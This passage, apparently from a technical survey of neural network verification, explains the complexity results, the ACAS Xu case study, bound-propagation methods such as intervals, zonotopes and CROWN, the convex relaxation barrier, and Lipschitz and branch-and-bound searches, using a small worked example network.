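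But the inputs are real numbers, so the verifier could cheat by choosing values between 0 and 1. The clauses "A or A or A" and "not A or not A or not A" contradict each other, yet A = ½ makes both gadgets return 1. The network therefore needs another gadget for each input x:

b = ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) − ½.

The two ReLUs add up to the distance between x and ½, so b is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1. The verifier searches for an input that makes every b zero and the total equal to the number of clauses. Such an input exists only if the formula has a solution.

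This version of the second gadget comes from *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021), which shows that the original did not work. Katz and colleagues had required their gadget's output to lie between 0 and a tiny number, but x = ½ gives an output of 0 and passes. They later corrected the mistake in a longer version of their paper, so the theorem stands.

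Sälzer and Lange also repaired the proof that the problem is in NP. The original proof used the counterexample as the evidence to check, without showing that its numbers are always short enough to check in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which neurons are on and which are off, because linear programming can then determine in polynomial time whether a counterexample with that pattern exists. Verification therefore takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit.

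The paper shows that the problem is still NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It is also NP-complete when all the weights and biases come from a set of three numbers: zero, one positive number and one negative number. An expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), shows that the problem remains in NP for any piecewise linear activation function.

These results are about finding a counterexample. Proving that none exists is coNP-complete, as Bollig points out in the 2026 lecture notes. A single altered image is enough to show that a network is not robust, and anyone can check it by running the network. Nobody knows of a kind of evidence that is equally short and can show robustness for every robust network.

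### What the hardness result means for trained networks

Unless a fast algorithm exists for every problem in NP, any exact verifier will take impossibly long on some networks. The theorem does not identify these networks. Its proof uses networks whose weights were chosen to encode a logic problem, which is not how training sets weights. Engineers routinely solve large NP-complete problems in scheduling and chip design because practical cases are often much easier than the worst ones.

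Trained networks could be easier in the same way, and the times Tjeng and colleagues measured suggest that some are. But those times differed by a factor of almost 40 between networks of identical design, so the design alone gives little idea of how long a proof will take. NP-completeness is therefore weak evidence that guarantees do not scale to large networks.

Some networks use smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid and tanh, which involve exponentials. Bollig describes a proof that deciding general properties of such networks is equivalent to a question about the exponential function that Alfred Tarski posed and that remains open. It is therefore unknown whether any algorithm could always give an answer for these networks, even with unlimited time, though one exists for ReLU networks.

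Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, are even harder to verify. No algorithm can decide, for every recurrent network, whether it accepts at least one sequence if sequences can be any length. The proof shows that these networks can simulate a type of random machine for which the same question is known to be undecidable.

Much less is known about transformers, the design behind today's language models. In their general form they can perform any computation, so no algorithm can answer every question about them. Bollig writes that researchers have yet to explore which restricted kinds of transformer a general method could verify.

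These results concern inputs of unlimited length or a very broad range of properties, so they do not rule out proving something about a transformer with an input of fixed size. α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP 2026, accepts transformers and smooth activation functions and handles them by bounding their outputs.

### Collision avoidance for drones

The first substantial system that researchers verified exactly was an early version of ACAS Xu, which tells a drone how to turn to avoid another aircraft. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and engineers worried that certified aircraft computers would not have enough memory to hold it. Researchers replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes.

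Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. It has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers and takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the system gives the one with the lowest score.

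Engineers had already tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests could not rule out bad advice in other encounters. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties. The table shows eight of them, with the total time Reluplex took on the queries it settled.

| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
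| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 for each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the other aircraft is far enough away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
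| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |

Reluplex also proved the remaining two properties, each for one network, in 28 and 6 hours. It split only a fraction of the 300 ReLUs along any line of search. The first property took about 1.5 million splits across 41 networks, which is negligible compared with 2³⁰⁰.

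The second property was itself at fault. The 35 networks that failed it were behaving acceptably, because they are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The refutation in the last row revealed a real disagreement between the network and the original table. Simulations had also detected this disagreement, and the developers planned to fix it by retraining.

Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness at five arbitrary inputs to one network. The quickest proof took one second. At the input that took longest, a proof took six seconds for a radius of 0.01 and four hours for a radius of 0.1. A larger radius covers a wider range of inputs and leaves more neurons unstable, so the time depends on the strength of the guarantee as well as on the network.

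Reluplex took about ten days in total on the queries it settled for the ten properties. ACAS Xu is still a benchmark in the yearly verification competition, where the time limits for all the queries in a benchmark can total at most six hours, so single queries probably no longer take two days. Most of the tools now run on graphics processors. The leading ones calculate quick bounds on the output and split the problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

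Having only five inputs made the problem much easier. Each neuron in the first hidden layer divides the input space along a flat boundary between the inputs that turn it on and those that leave it off. In a space with few dimensions, these boundaries cannot cross in enough ways to produce every combination of on and off. The first layer of an ACAS Xu network has 50 neurons, which would have 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵, if they were independent. With five inputs, at most 2.4 million of these can occur. Later layers divide the space further, but they start from far fewer pieces.

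The inputs also have physical meanings, so an engineer can write "the other aircraft is directly ahead and close" as a range of distances and angles, and a pilot can judge whether the required advice is sensible. If the right advice is in doubt, they can look up the intended answer in the original table. The proofs cover whole classes of situations that matter for safety, but they do not show that drones following the advice will never collide, because that also depends on how the aircraft move.

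An image classifier has none of these advantages. Even a 28-by-28-pixel image of a digit gives the network 784 inputs, enough to make all 2⁵⁰ on/off combinations of 50 neurons possible. Ranges of values for individual pixels also can't describe what makes an image a seven.

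## Bounding a network's outputs layer by layer

A verifier can avoid going through cases if it does not need the exact maximum of the output. For the small network with two inputs, a proof that y is at most 2.4 is enough to show that y stays below 2.5, even though the true maximum is 2. The verifier can pass a simplified set of values through the network one layer at a time, as long as the set always contains every value the neurons could take. If every output in the final set meets the postcondition, the network's real outputs meet it too, so the method is sound. It is incomplete because the final set may be too large to prove the property even when it is true.

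### Intervals

The simplest set is a separate range for each neuron. The part of a layer that computes Wx + b, before the activation function, is called affine. If the inputs to a layer lie between l and u, its affine part has these limits:

lower limit = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

upper limit = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

Here W⁺ is W with the negative weights set to zero, and W⁻ is W with the positive weights set to zero. To get the upper limit, the verifier multiplies each positive weight by the highest value its input could take, and each negative weight by the lowest. It applies a ReLU to both ends of the range. This method, interval bound propagation, takes only a few times as long as running the network once.

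In the small network, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both range from −2 to 2, so each hidden neuron ranges from 0 to 2, which bounds y between 0 and 4. These bounds are too loose to prove that y < 2.5. The output cannot actually reach 4, because both hidden neurons would have to equal 2 at once, and the first equals 2 only when x₂ is 1, while the second does only when x₂ is −1. The bounds miss this conflict because they are computed from each neuron's range separately.

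### Zonotopes and star sets

A zonotope describes the values in a layer as a centre v plus multiples of shared symbols e₁, e₂ and so on, each between −1 and 1. In matrix form, the values are v + Me. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the rule for an affine layer with weights W and biases b, whose outputs are (Wv + b) + (WM)e. The rule is exact, so affine layers don't loosen the bounds.

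In the small network, x₁ is e₁ and x₂ is e₂, so the sums entering the ReLUs are z₁ = e₁ + e₂ and z₂ = e₁ − e₂. An unstable ReLU has a bend in it, which a zonotope cannot represent exactly. The usual solution is to enclose it between two parallel lines. If the sum z ranges from l to u, the lines are λz and λ(z − l), with λ = u/(u − l). A new symbol stands for the position between them. With l = −2 and u = 2, this gives:

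h₁ = z₁/2 + 1/2 + e₃/2

h₂ = z₂/2 + 1/2 + e₄/2

y = 1 + e₁ + e₃/2 + e₄/2

The symbol e₂ has cancelled out, and y lies between −1 and 3. The upper limit is tighter than the 4 that intervals gave, but the lower limit is looser than the 0 they gave, because the lower line dips below zero. A verifier can run both methods and keep the tighter limit on each side.

Every unstable neuron adds a symbol, so the description grows as it passes through the network. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that tools limit the number of symbols by occasionally removing some. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) tested the effect of keeping symbols, using a recurrent network that predicts the next character of a text. The experiment measured how much one earlier character's numerical representation could change without affecting the prediction. The verifier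 could prove nothing about characters 128 or more places back when it carried its approximation errors as plain ranges. It still proved robustness at 1,024 places when it turned the errors into symbols and kept up to 2,048 of them. Using symbols took 135 seconds instead of 3, and the experiment covered only six samples.

A star set is a zonotope with linear constraints on its symbols. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) defines it as all the points c + e₁v₁ + … + eₘvₘ whose symbols satisfy Pe ≤ q. The constraints allow a tighter shape for an unstable ReLU, a triangle bounded by h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ λ(z − l). In the small network, the triangles give limits of 0 and 3, matching the best limits from the two earlier methods. But the verifier has to solve a linear program to find each limit.

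Star sets can also describe uncertainty in the weights, such as rounding errors from storing a network in a compact number format. Tumlin and colleagues tested this on a digit classifier with five hidden layers. They let every weight in one layer shift by 0.2 per cent of that layer's range, which corresponds to rounding to 8 bits. Their tool proved that the classification would not change for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method. Its linear programs took much longer to solve when the affected layer was wide or several layers were affected.

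### Linear bounds traced back to the inputs

The most widely used methods avoid linear programs and express each limit as a linear function of the network's inputs. CROWN, from 2018, and DeepPoly, from 2019, are the best known. They enclose an unstable ReLU between two lines that need not be parallel:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line passes through the origin with slope α. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows that zonotopes are the special case in which α equals the slope of the upper line. It reports that CROWN and DeepPoly achieve better results because they don't require the two slopes to be equal.

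The verifier works backwards from the output. For the upper limit on y in the small network, it takes these steps:

1. It starts with y = h₁ + h₂.
2. Both coefficients are positive, so it replaces each hidden value with its upper line, which gives y ≤ (z₁/2 + 1) + (z₂/2 + 1).
3. It replaces z₁ with x₁ + x₂ and z₂ with x₁ − x₂, which gives y ≤ x₁ + 2.
4. Since x₁ is at most 1, y is at most 3.

If a coefficient were negative, the verifier would use the lower line in step 2. In a larger network, it repeats steps 2 and 3 for every layer until it has a bound of the form Ax + b. For inputs within an L∞ distance ε of an image x₀, the largest value of this bound is Ax₀ + b plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients in A.

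The verifier needs limits l and u for a neuron before it can draw that neuron's lines. It finds them by running the same backward calculation from that neuron instead of from the output, so a full analysis takes many backward passes.

The resulting upper bound, 3, is still too high to prove y < 2.5. When x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, both sums are 1, so each hidden neuron returns 1, but the upper line allows 1.5. The line is that high because it has to reach 2 when the sum is 2. Either sum can reach 2, but when one does, the other is 0. Because the lines bound each ReLU separately, they allow combinations of hidden values that never occur.

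### Tuning the slopes

CROWN and DeepPoly fix α in advance by a simple rule, such as 1 if u is larger than −l and 0 otherwise. Any value from 0 to 1 is sound, but the best one depends on the property being checked. α-CROWN calculates how the final limit would change with each slope and improves the slopes step by step by gradient ascent. It can stop at any point, because every intermediate result is a valid limit.

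The lower limit on y depends on the slopes. If both slopes are 1, the backward calculation gives y ≥ 2x₁, so the limit is −2. Slopes of 1/2 give y ≥ x₁ and a limit of −1, and slopes of 0 give a limit of 0, which is the true minimum. Gradient ascent would therefore move both slopes to 0.

Adjusting the slopes would not help with the upper limit of 3, because that calculation used only the upper lines, which have no adjustable slope. In a deeper network, the slopes usually affect the upper limits too, because a negative weight turns a low value in one layer into a high value in the next.

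### How the bounds loosen with depth and width

Interval bounds loosen quickly because they discard the relations between neurons at every layer. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) illustrates this with the same two sums, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, without ReLUs. Adding the sums gives 2x₁, which ranges from −2 to 2, but intervals give −4 to 4. If a network repeated this pair of sums in every layer, the true range would double every two layers, while the interval bounds would double every layer. After 20 layers, the true range would be ±1,024 and the interval bounds would be ±1,048,576.

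Tracing values back to the inputs removes this error, but ReLUs add another. The upper line is furthest above the ReLU when z is 0, where the gap is −ul/(u − l). For a range from −2 to 2 the gap is 1, and for a range from −20 to 20 it is 10. A loose range in one layer therefore produces larger gaps, which make the ranges in the next layer even looser. Salman and colleagues warn that this can be a problem for very deep networks and for recurrent networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly.

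Wider layers also loosen the bounds because the gaps of all the unstable neurons feeding into a neuron add up, each multiplied by the size of its weight. Real inputs rarely push all those neurons to their worst values at once, but a method that encloses each ReLU separately has to allow for that possibility.

*Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) includes a test of zonotopes on networks whose output repeatedly becomes their next input. With three layers, a measure of looseness rose from 1.3 to 4.3 over 33 steps. With eight layers, the median size of the zonotope passed one million after eleven steps and exceeded 10³⁷ after 30. About a third of the 60 eight-layer runs did much better, so depth alone does not determine the outcome.

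### The convex relaxation barrier

Better lines cannot remove all of this looseness. For a ReLU whose sum ranges from l to u, the triangle used in star sets is the smallest convex set containing the function's graph. (A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.) Salman and colleagues proved that a large family of methods, including intervals, zonotopes, CROWN and DeepPoly, cannot give a tighter limit than the best one obtainable with triangles. Tuning the slopes can only bring a limit closer to this barrier.

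The barrier also applies to methods that use duality, a standard way of bounding an optimisation problem by replacing its constraints with penalties. The paper proves that the best possible bound is the same even for the dual methods that start from the network's exact equations, without using the triangle.

In the small network the barrier is 3. The limits of −2 and 2 on each sum are already exact, and y can reach 3 within the two triangles, so no method in this family can prove y < 2.5 without splitting the problem into cases.

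Salman and colleagues then measured how much the barrier matters in practice. They computed the best triangle-based limits for real networks by solving a separate linear program for each limit on each neuron, which took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table shows results for four networks that classify digits, each with only two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The robust error is the share of test images that the network mislabels after some change within the radius, including images it mislabels without any change.

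| How the network was trained | Radius | Robust error, from an exact verifier | Proved limit, best triangles | Proved limit, quick method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.03 | Between 20.4% and 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.03 | Between 4.2% and 5.8% | 10.0% | 13.4% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | Between 16.3% and 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| To suit the quick method | 0.1 | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

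The exact verifier was limited to an hour per image and often ran out of time, so three of its results are ranges. The best triangles improved on the quick method but needed an enormous amount of computation, and they still left the proved error of the third network at least 27 percentage points too high.

The paper also compared the largest radius each method could prove with the smallest change an attack needed. For digit classifiers trained normally or on adversarial examples, the attack needed a change 1.5 to 5 times as large as the proven radius. These comparisons used only ten images per data set, and some of the gap may come from weaknesses in the attack.

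These networks have 200 hidden neurons, so the barrier is not a result of size. A faster computer would not remove it either, because the barrier limits what the method can prove however long it runs. The barrier mattered much less for the network in the last row, whose training took the proof method into account. Salman and colleagues note that the barrier need not be a problem for researchers who can choose how to train the network.

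### Ways past the barrier

One way past the barrier, used in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020), is to look at the individual inputs to a ReLU instead of only their sum, while still treating one neuron at a time. In the small network, h₁ cannot exceed 1 + x₂, because neither x₁ + x₂ nor zero can. For the same reason, h₂ cannot exceed 1 − x₂. Adding these limits gives y ≤ 2, which is exact and proves the property. The paper's fast algorithm also beat the best possible triangle-based method on a set of standard test networks.

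Another way is to write constraints that involve several neurons at once. In the small network, h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 holds for every allowed input. Checking the four corners of the input range is enough to prove this, because the left side is convex and the right side is linear. This constraint also gives y ≤ 2. But a large network has an enormous number of possible groups of neurons, and calculating good constraints for all the neurons takes a long time.

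Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, therefore calculate such constraints for only a small selection of neurons. They choose them with rules that verifiers already use to decide where to split a problem, since those rules target neurons with poor bounds. Adding the method to the Marabou verifier let it solve 49 per cent more robustness queries on digit classifiers and reduced the running time by 17 per cent. This is a useful gain on small networks, but it does not show how well the method would work on large ones.

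Semidefinite programming adds variables for the products of pairs of neuron values, which capture how the neurons vary together. Rosen (2026), in *(DNN)^2*, also requires these products to be nonnegative. The resulting bounds were consistently tighter than those of the standard semidefinite method and often matched the exact answer. The main obstacle is size, because a network with 10,000 neurons has a table of 100 million products, and the usual solvers cannot handle problems of this type at a practical scale. Rosen's method breaks the table into smaller factors to make the calculation manageable.

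### The cost in memory

A linear bound is quick to calculate but can take a lot of memory, because it has a coefficient for every pair of a neuron and an input. VGG16, an image classifier from 2014, has 150,528 inputs (224 × 224 pixels in three colours), and one of its layers has 401,408 neurons (512 × 28 × 28). Bounding that layer in terms of the inputs therefore takes about 60 billion coefficients. At 4 bytes each, they fill 242 gigabytes, more than 400 times the memory taken by all the network's weights. The verifier needs two such sets, one for the lower bounds and one for the upper.

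A verifier can reduce this figure. Each neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a patch of the image, so many coefficients are zero and the verifier doesn't need to store them. It can also process the neurons in batches, which saves memory but takes longer.

Developers who train large networks divide them among several graphics processors (GPUs), and Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried dividing verification the same way. They adapted two techniques to the software behind α,β-CROWN and tested both on two GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory each.

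Tensor parallelism divides both the weights and the coefficients among GPUs. For a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, it reduced the peak memory on each GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. But calculating tight limits for ReLUs inside the divided layers would require the GPUs to exchange data constantly, so the program uses intervals there. On digit classifiers with 256 neurons per layer, the final limits were unchanged for the shallowest network, 256×2, but changed by up to 5.6 for 256×4 and up to 792 for 256×6. The limits remained sound, but the deeper networks lost much of the benefit of linear relaxation.

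Fully sharded data parallelism divides only the stored weights among the GPUs and reassembles each layer when the calculation reaches it. The arithmetic does not change, so the bounds matched those from a single GPU bit for bit. Peak memory fell by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks. The savings were limited because each GPU still holds all of the coefficients.

Neither figure applies when the software tunes the slopes and splits the problem into cases, which is how people usually run it. The program then stores separate slopes for each neuron, each question about the output and each case it is working on. For the 256×6 network, the weights took 1.5 megabytes and the slopes, which the paper calls alpha tensors, took about 1.5 gigabytes. Dividing the weights saved no memory and added about 4 megabytes of overhead. An image classifier with 95 megabytes of weights needed more than 4 gigabytes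 for its slopes.

More GPUs will therefore not remove the memory limit until someone also divides the slopes among them, which Vorobyov and Ilyushin name as the next step. Users can already reduce memory use by working on fewer cases at once, which takes longer. Peak memory was 1.5 gigabytes with up to 4,096 cases at once and 212 megabytes with up to 512.

### Attention and softmax

Transformers need further approximations because of their attention layers. A transformer represents each word or image patch, called a token, as a vector. For each token, an attention layer calculates a score for every token by multiplying two vectors together. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to take a weighted average of a third set of vectors. The formula for the weights is called softmax:

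aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K))

Both vectors in each product depend on the input, so the product is not linear, and it cannot be split into linear "on" and "off" cases as a ReLU can. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) handled attention with an extended kind of zonotope. More recently, *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues) proposed two linear enclosures for the products, with parameters that a verifier can adjust.

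Softmax is hard to bound tightly because its outputs must sum to 1. With two scores, each between −1 and 1, each weight can be anything from 0.12 to 0.88, but when one is 0.88 the other must be 0.12. If the weights are used to average two numbers that are both 10, the result is always 10. Interval bounds allow both weights to be low or high at once, so they give a range from 2.4 to 17.6. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) avoids much of this loss of precision by describing all the weights with the same symbols, as an ordinary zonotope does for the neurons in a layer.

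*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) removes another source of looseness by calculating the exact minimum of a weighted average when each score has its own range. Raising a score always moves the average towards the number it belongs to, so the average is lowest when the scores of the smaller numbers are at the top of their ranges and those of the larger numbers are at the bottom. After sorting the K numbers, a verifier has to try only K + 1 combinations of endpoints instead of 2ᴷ. In small tests, the calculation took less than a tenth of a second, compared with 2 to 19 seconds for a linear enclosure of softmax. The result is exact only if the scores can vary independently within their ranges, because the method ignores any relations between them.

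Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models but have not yet proved much about a whole model's behaviour. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) analysed layers of GPT-2 and of several newer models with one to two billion parameters. They asked whether the simpler network that researchers use to interpret a layer stays close to the original when synonyms replace words in a sentence. They did not try to prove that the models' answers were safe or correct.

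For an early layer of GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff proved that one such network typically differed from the original by less than 1 in any coordinate, about as much as swapping in synonyms could change the layer's values. The differences were larger in later layers, and attacks confirmed that loose bounds were not the only reason. They built the set of possible values separately for each layer, from the values that altered sentences produced there, because the verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model".

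*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a more flexible kind of zonotope, whose symbols can be multiplied together and must satisfy polynomial constraints. Its synthetic experiments include a two-layer transformer with 1,218 parameters that classifies four-token sequences into two classes.

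## Searches whose upper and lower bounds converge

Methods with converging bounds, one of the four kinds that Huang and colleagues list, improve a lower and an upper bound until they meet. This avoids the problems of exact solvers, which give no answer until they finish, and of quick linear bounds, which may stay too loose however long the user waits.

The small network with two inputs returns 2 for the inputs 1 and 0, so 2 is a lower bound on its largest output. Linear relaxation gave an upper bound of 3. A search would then try to raise the lower bound or reduce the upper bound.

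A user can stop such a search at any time and keep what it has proved. If the search has shown that the smallest change that alters a classifier's answer lies between 0.02 and 0.05, an engineer knows that no change below 0.02 alters the answer and has an example of a change of 0.05 that does. But a proof that the bounds converge doesn't establish how fast they converge, and the gap could take centuries to become small enough to be useful.

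### Searching over the inputs

*Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) presented DeepGO, a tool that searches over a network's inputs. It uses the Lipschitz constant to bound how far the output can rise or fall between two inputs it has tried.

Suppose x₂ is fixed at 0 in the small network. The output is then twice ReLU(x₁), and its Lipschitz constant is 2. A search of this kind would find the largest output in three runs of the network:

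1. It runs the network at both ends of the range. The output is 0 at x₁ = −1 and 2 at x₁ = 1, so the maximum is at least 2.
2. The output can rise by at most 2 per unit from either end. Lines with that slope cross at x₁ = 0.5, at a height of 3, so the maximum is at most 3.
3. It runs the network at x₁ = 0.5, where the output is 1. The new lines cross at a height of 2 on both sides of this point, so the maximum is at most 2.

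The bounds have met. A constant of 4 would also be valid, but the upper bound would still be 2.19 after five runs.

Ruan and colleagues proved that the two bounds always converge for one input, and extended the proof to several inputs by nesting the searches. With two inputs, x₁ and x₂, the tool runs a complete search over x₂ for each value of x₁ it evaluates. Nesting only adds the searches' errors together, but it multiplies their numbers of runs.

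DeepGO doesn't encode the network's neurons, so the number of neurons matters only because it affects how long each run of the network takes and how large the Lipschitz constant is. On a network with two inputs and 1,000 hidden neurons, DeepGO took 1.8 seconds on a laptop. A tool that used mixed-integer programming took almost eight minutes on a workstation with 23 processor cores, and Reluplex timed out.

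The tests on images were much more limited. Ruan and colleagues used networks with up to 19 layers, but they shrank pictures of digits to 14 by 14 pixels and let only eight of the 196 pixels (4 per cent) vary, each over its full range. In one case, they proved that a network's confidence that a digit was a zero could not fall below 74 per cent whatever the values of those eight pixels, so its answer could not change.

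The number of runs a grid search needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Suppose each input ranges from 0 to 1, the output has a Lipschitz constant of L in the L∞ norm, and the user wants to know the output's maximum to within e. Each run of the network covers the inputs within e/L of the point tested, so the grid needs a point every 2e/L along each input. For d inputs, that makes about (L/2e)ᵈ points.

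With L = 10 and e = 0.1, the grid has 50ᵈ points. Five inputs need about 3 × 10⁸ runs, which would take five minutes at a million runs per second. Eight inputs would take more than a year. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values and would need about 10⁵²¹⁹ runs.

DeepGO needs fewer runs than a grid search because it concentrates on regions where the output might still beat the best value found. But Ruan and colleagues proved that the problem it solves is NP-complete in the number of inputs that may change, so no known method of skipping regions is fast in every case.

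### When the Lipschitz constant is only an estimate

The bounds can be wrong if the Lipschitz constant is too small. To converge faster, DeepGO can estimate the constant by multiplying the steepest slope found so far by a number slightly above 1. This estimate can be too small even in the small network. When x₁ is 0, the output is the absolute value of x₂. A search for the smallest output that starts at x₂ = −1 and x₂ = 1 finds an output of 1 at both points. The slope between them is zero, so the estimated constant is also zero, and the search stops and reports a minimum of 1 when the true minimum is 0.

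Ruan and colleagues argue that the estimated constant becomes large enough in the limit, but a search that stops early may end before that happens. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) applies the same rule without inspecting the network's weights. Without a separate proof that the constant is large enough, such a search gives estimates, not guarantees.

### A game played on an image

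Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, searched for the smallest change to an image that alters a network's answer. They considered only a grid of images, in which each pixel differs from the original by a multiple of τ. If τ is small enough, the nearest adversarial example on the grid is at most √n·τ/2 farther from the original in L2 distance than the true nearest one, where n is the number of pixels. For a 784-pixel image of a digit, this bound is 14τ.

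The steps are small enough if the label cannot change unnoticed between grid points. Wu and colleagues guarantee this by comparing the size of a grid cell with the winning label's margin and the Lipschitz constants of the scores. The condition must hold at every grid point, including any near the boundary between two labels, where the margin is almost zero, so it can require extremely small steps.

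They treat the search as a game in which two players take turns. The first picks a region of the image, and the second changes one pixel in it by one step. Two different algorithms play the game:

- Monte Carlo tree search tries promising sequences of moves and completes them at random. Each adversarial example it finds gives an upper bound on the smallest harmful change.
- A search called A* works outwards from the original image. The lower bound rises each time it has ruled out every grid image up to some distance.

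For one picture of a handwritten 4, the upper bound reached 2.84 after a few rounds, while the lower bound was 0.012, about the same as changing a single pixel by three of its 255 grey levels. Each round of the A* search took minutes at first and later hours. With a fixed number of rounds, the gap between the bounds widened as Wu and colleagues let the players change more regions of the image.

These results agree with the paper's analysis, which found that the time needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The game has an estimated 10⁶⁰ positions for a small image and 10⁴⁷⁰ for a large photograph. The upper bound is useful for finding weaknesses, but the safety guarantee is the lower bound, which was more than 200 times smaller.

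### Searching over camera angles instead of pixels

Lipschitz search is more practical when a few numbers control the whole image. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a moving camera's images of a flat object, such as a road sign or a runway. Turning the camera can change thousands of pixels, but the search needs to cover only the angle.

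For each pixel, the method tries several angles and fits straight lines that should stay above or below the pixel's value. The value might still cross a line at an angle the method didn't try. A Lipschitz search finds the largest possible crossing to within a small tolerance, and the method moves the line by that amount plus the tolerance. The camera's geometry gives an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant, so the resulting lines are sound. A standard verifier then uses them as the precondition for the network.

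This version was up to 89 per cent faster than an earlier one and gave bounds up to 7 per cent tighter. Durand and colleagues also applied it to a network that determines whether a runway is visible, and found that camera movement could make the network's outputs unreliable. The approach assumes that the object is flat and that nothing blocks the view. It also relies on another method to verify the network itself.

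### Splitting neurons with branch and bound

The leading verifiers use branch and bound, which combines quick bounds with the case splitting used by exact solvers. The verifier first bounds the output for the whole problem. If the bound is too loose, it picks an unstable ReLU, splits the problem into one case where the ReLU is on and another where the ReLU is off, and bounds each case separately. It then continues splitting only the unsettled cases.

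In the small network, the first bound on y is 3, and the property to prove is y < 2.5. Splitting the first neuron gives two cases:

- If the first neuron is off, h₁ is 0, and the upper line for the second neuron gives y ≤ 2. This settles the case.
- If the first neuron is on, h₁ equals x₁ + x₂. Adding the upper line for h₂ gives y ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which still reaches 3 when both inputs are 1.

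The overall bound is the larger of the two, so one split leaves it at 3. The verifier then splits the second neuron in the unsettled case. Each half has a bound of 2, which proves the property. The proof took three final cases instead of the four an exhaustive check would need.

The largest output found by running the network is a lower bound on the maximum, and the largest upper bound among the remaining cases is an upper bound on the maximum. Once the verifier has fixed every unstable ReLU in a case as active or inactive, the network is linear there and the upper bound for that case can be exact. A ReLU network has finitely many such cases, so the lower and upper bounds on the maximum must eventually meet. But k unstable neurons can produce 2ᵏ cases, and the verifier has to examine more of them when its bounds are loose.

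Splitting a case can make the bound worse. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the splits that α,β-CROWN made on five small image classifiers. The bound held steady or improved in 96.6 to 99.9 per cent of the steps from a case to one of its halves. In the rest it got worse, because the verifier tunes the slopes of its lines separately for each case and may not find the best ones. A verifier can always keep the earlier bound, which remains valid for both halves.

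Because splitting neurons usually improves the bounds, Ren and colleagues let the verifier split several at once, doubling the number each time until it settles the case. The verifier then searches backwards for the smallest number of splits that would have been enough. This method and a version that predicts how many splits a case needs reduced average verification time by 17 to 30 per cent on 500 problems.

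### Learning from earlier splits

Each split also restricts the inputs, and a verifier can use these restrictions to tighten its bounds. When both neurons in the small network are off, neither x₁ + x₂ nor x₁ − x₂ can be positive. Subtracting half of each expression from x₁ therefore cannot lower the value, and the result is zero, so x₁ ≤ 0. A bound that ignored the splits would let x₁ reach 1.

β-CROWN does this for the output. It multiplies each restriction by a weight, β, and adds the result to the linear bound. The bound is sound for any weight of zero or more, so the verifier can tune the weights by gradient ascent, as it does the slopes.

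Another option is to add cutting planes, which are extra constraints that rule out impossible combinations of neuron values. In the small network, h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 is one such constraint. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list two methods in α,β-CROWN that add such constraints, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS.

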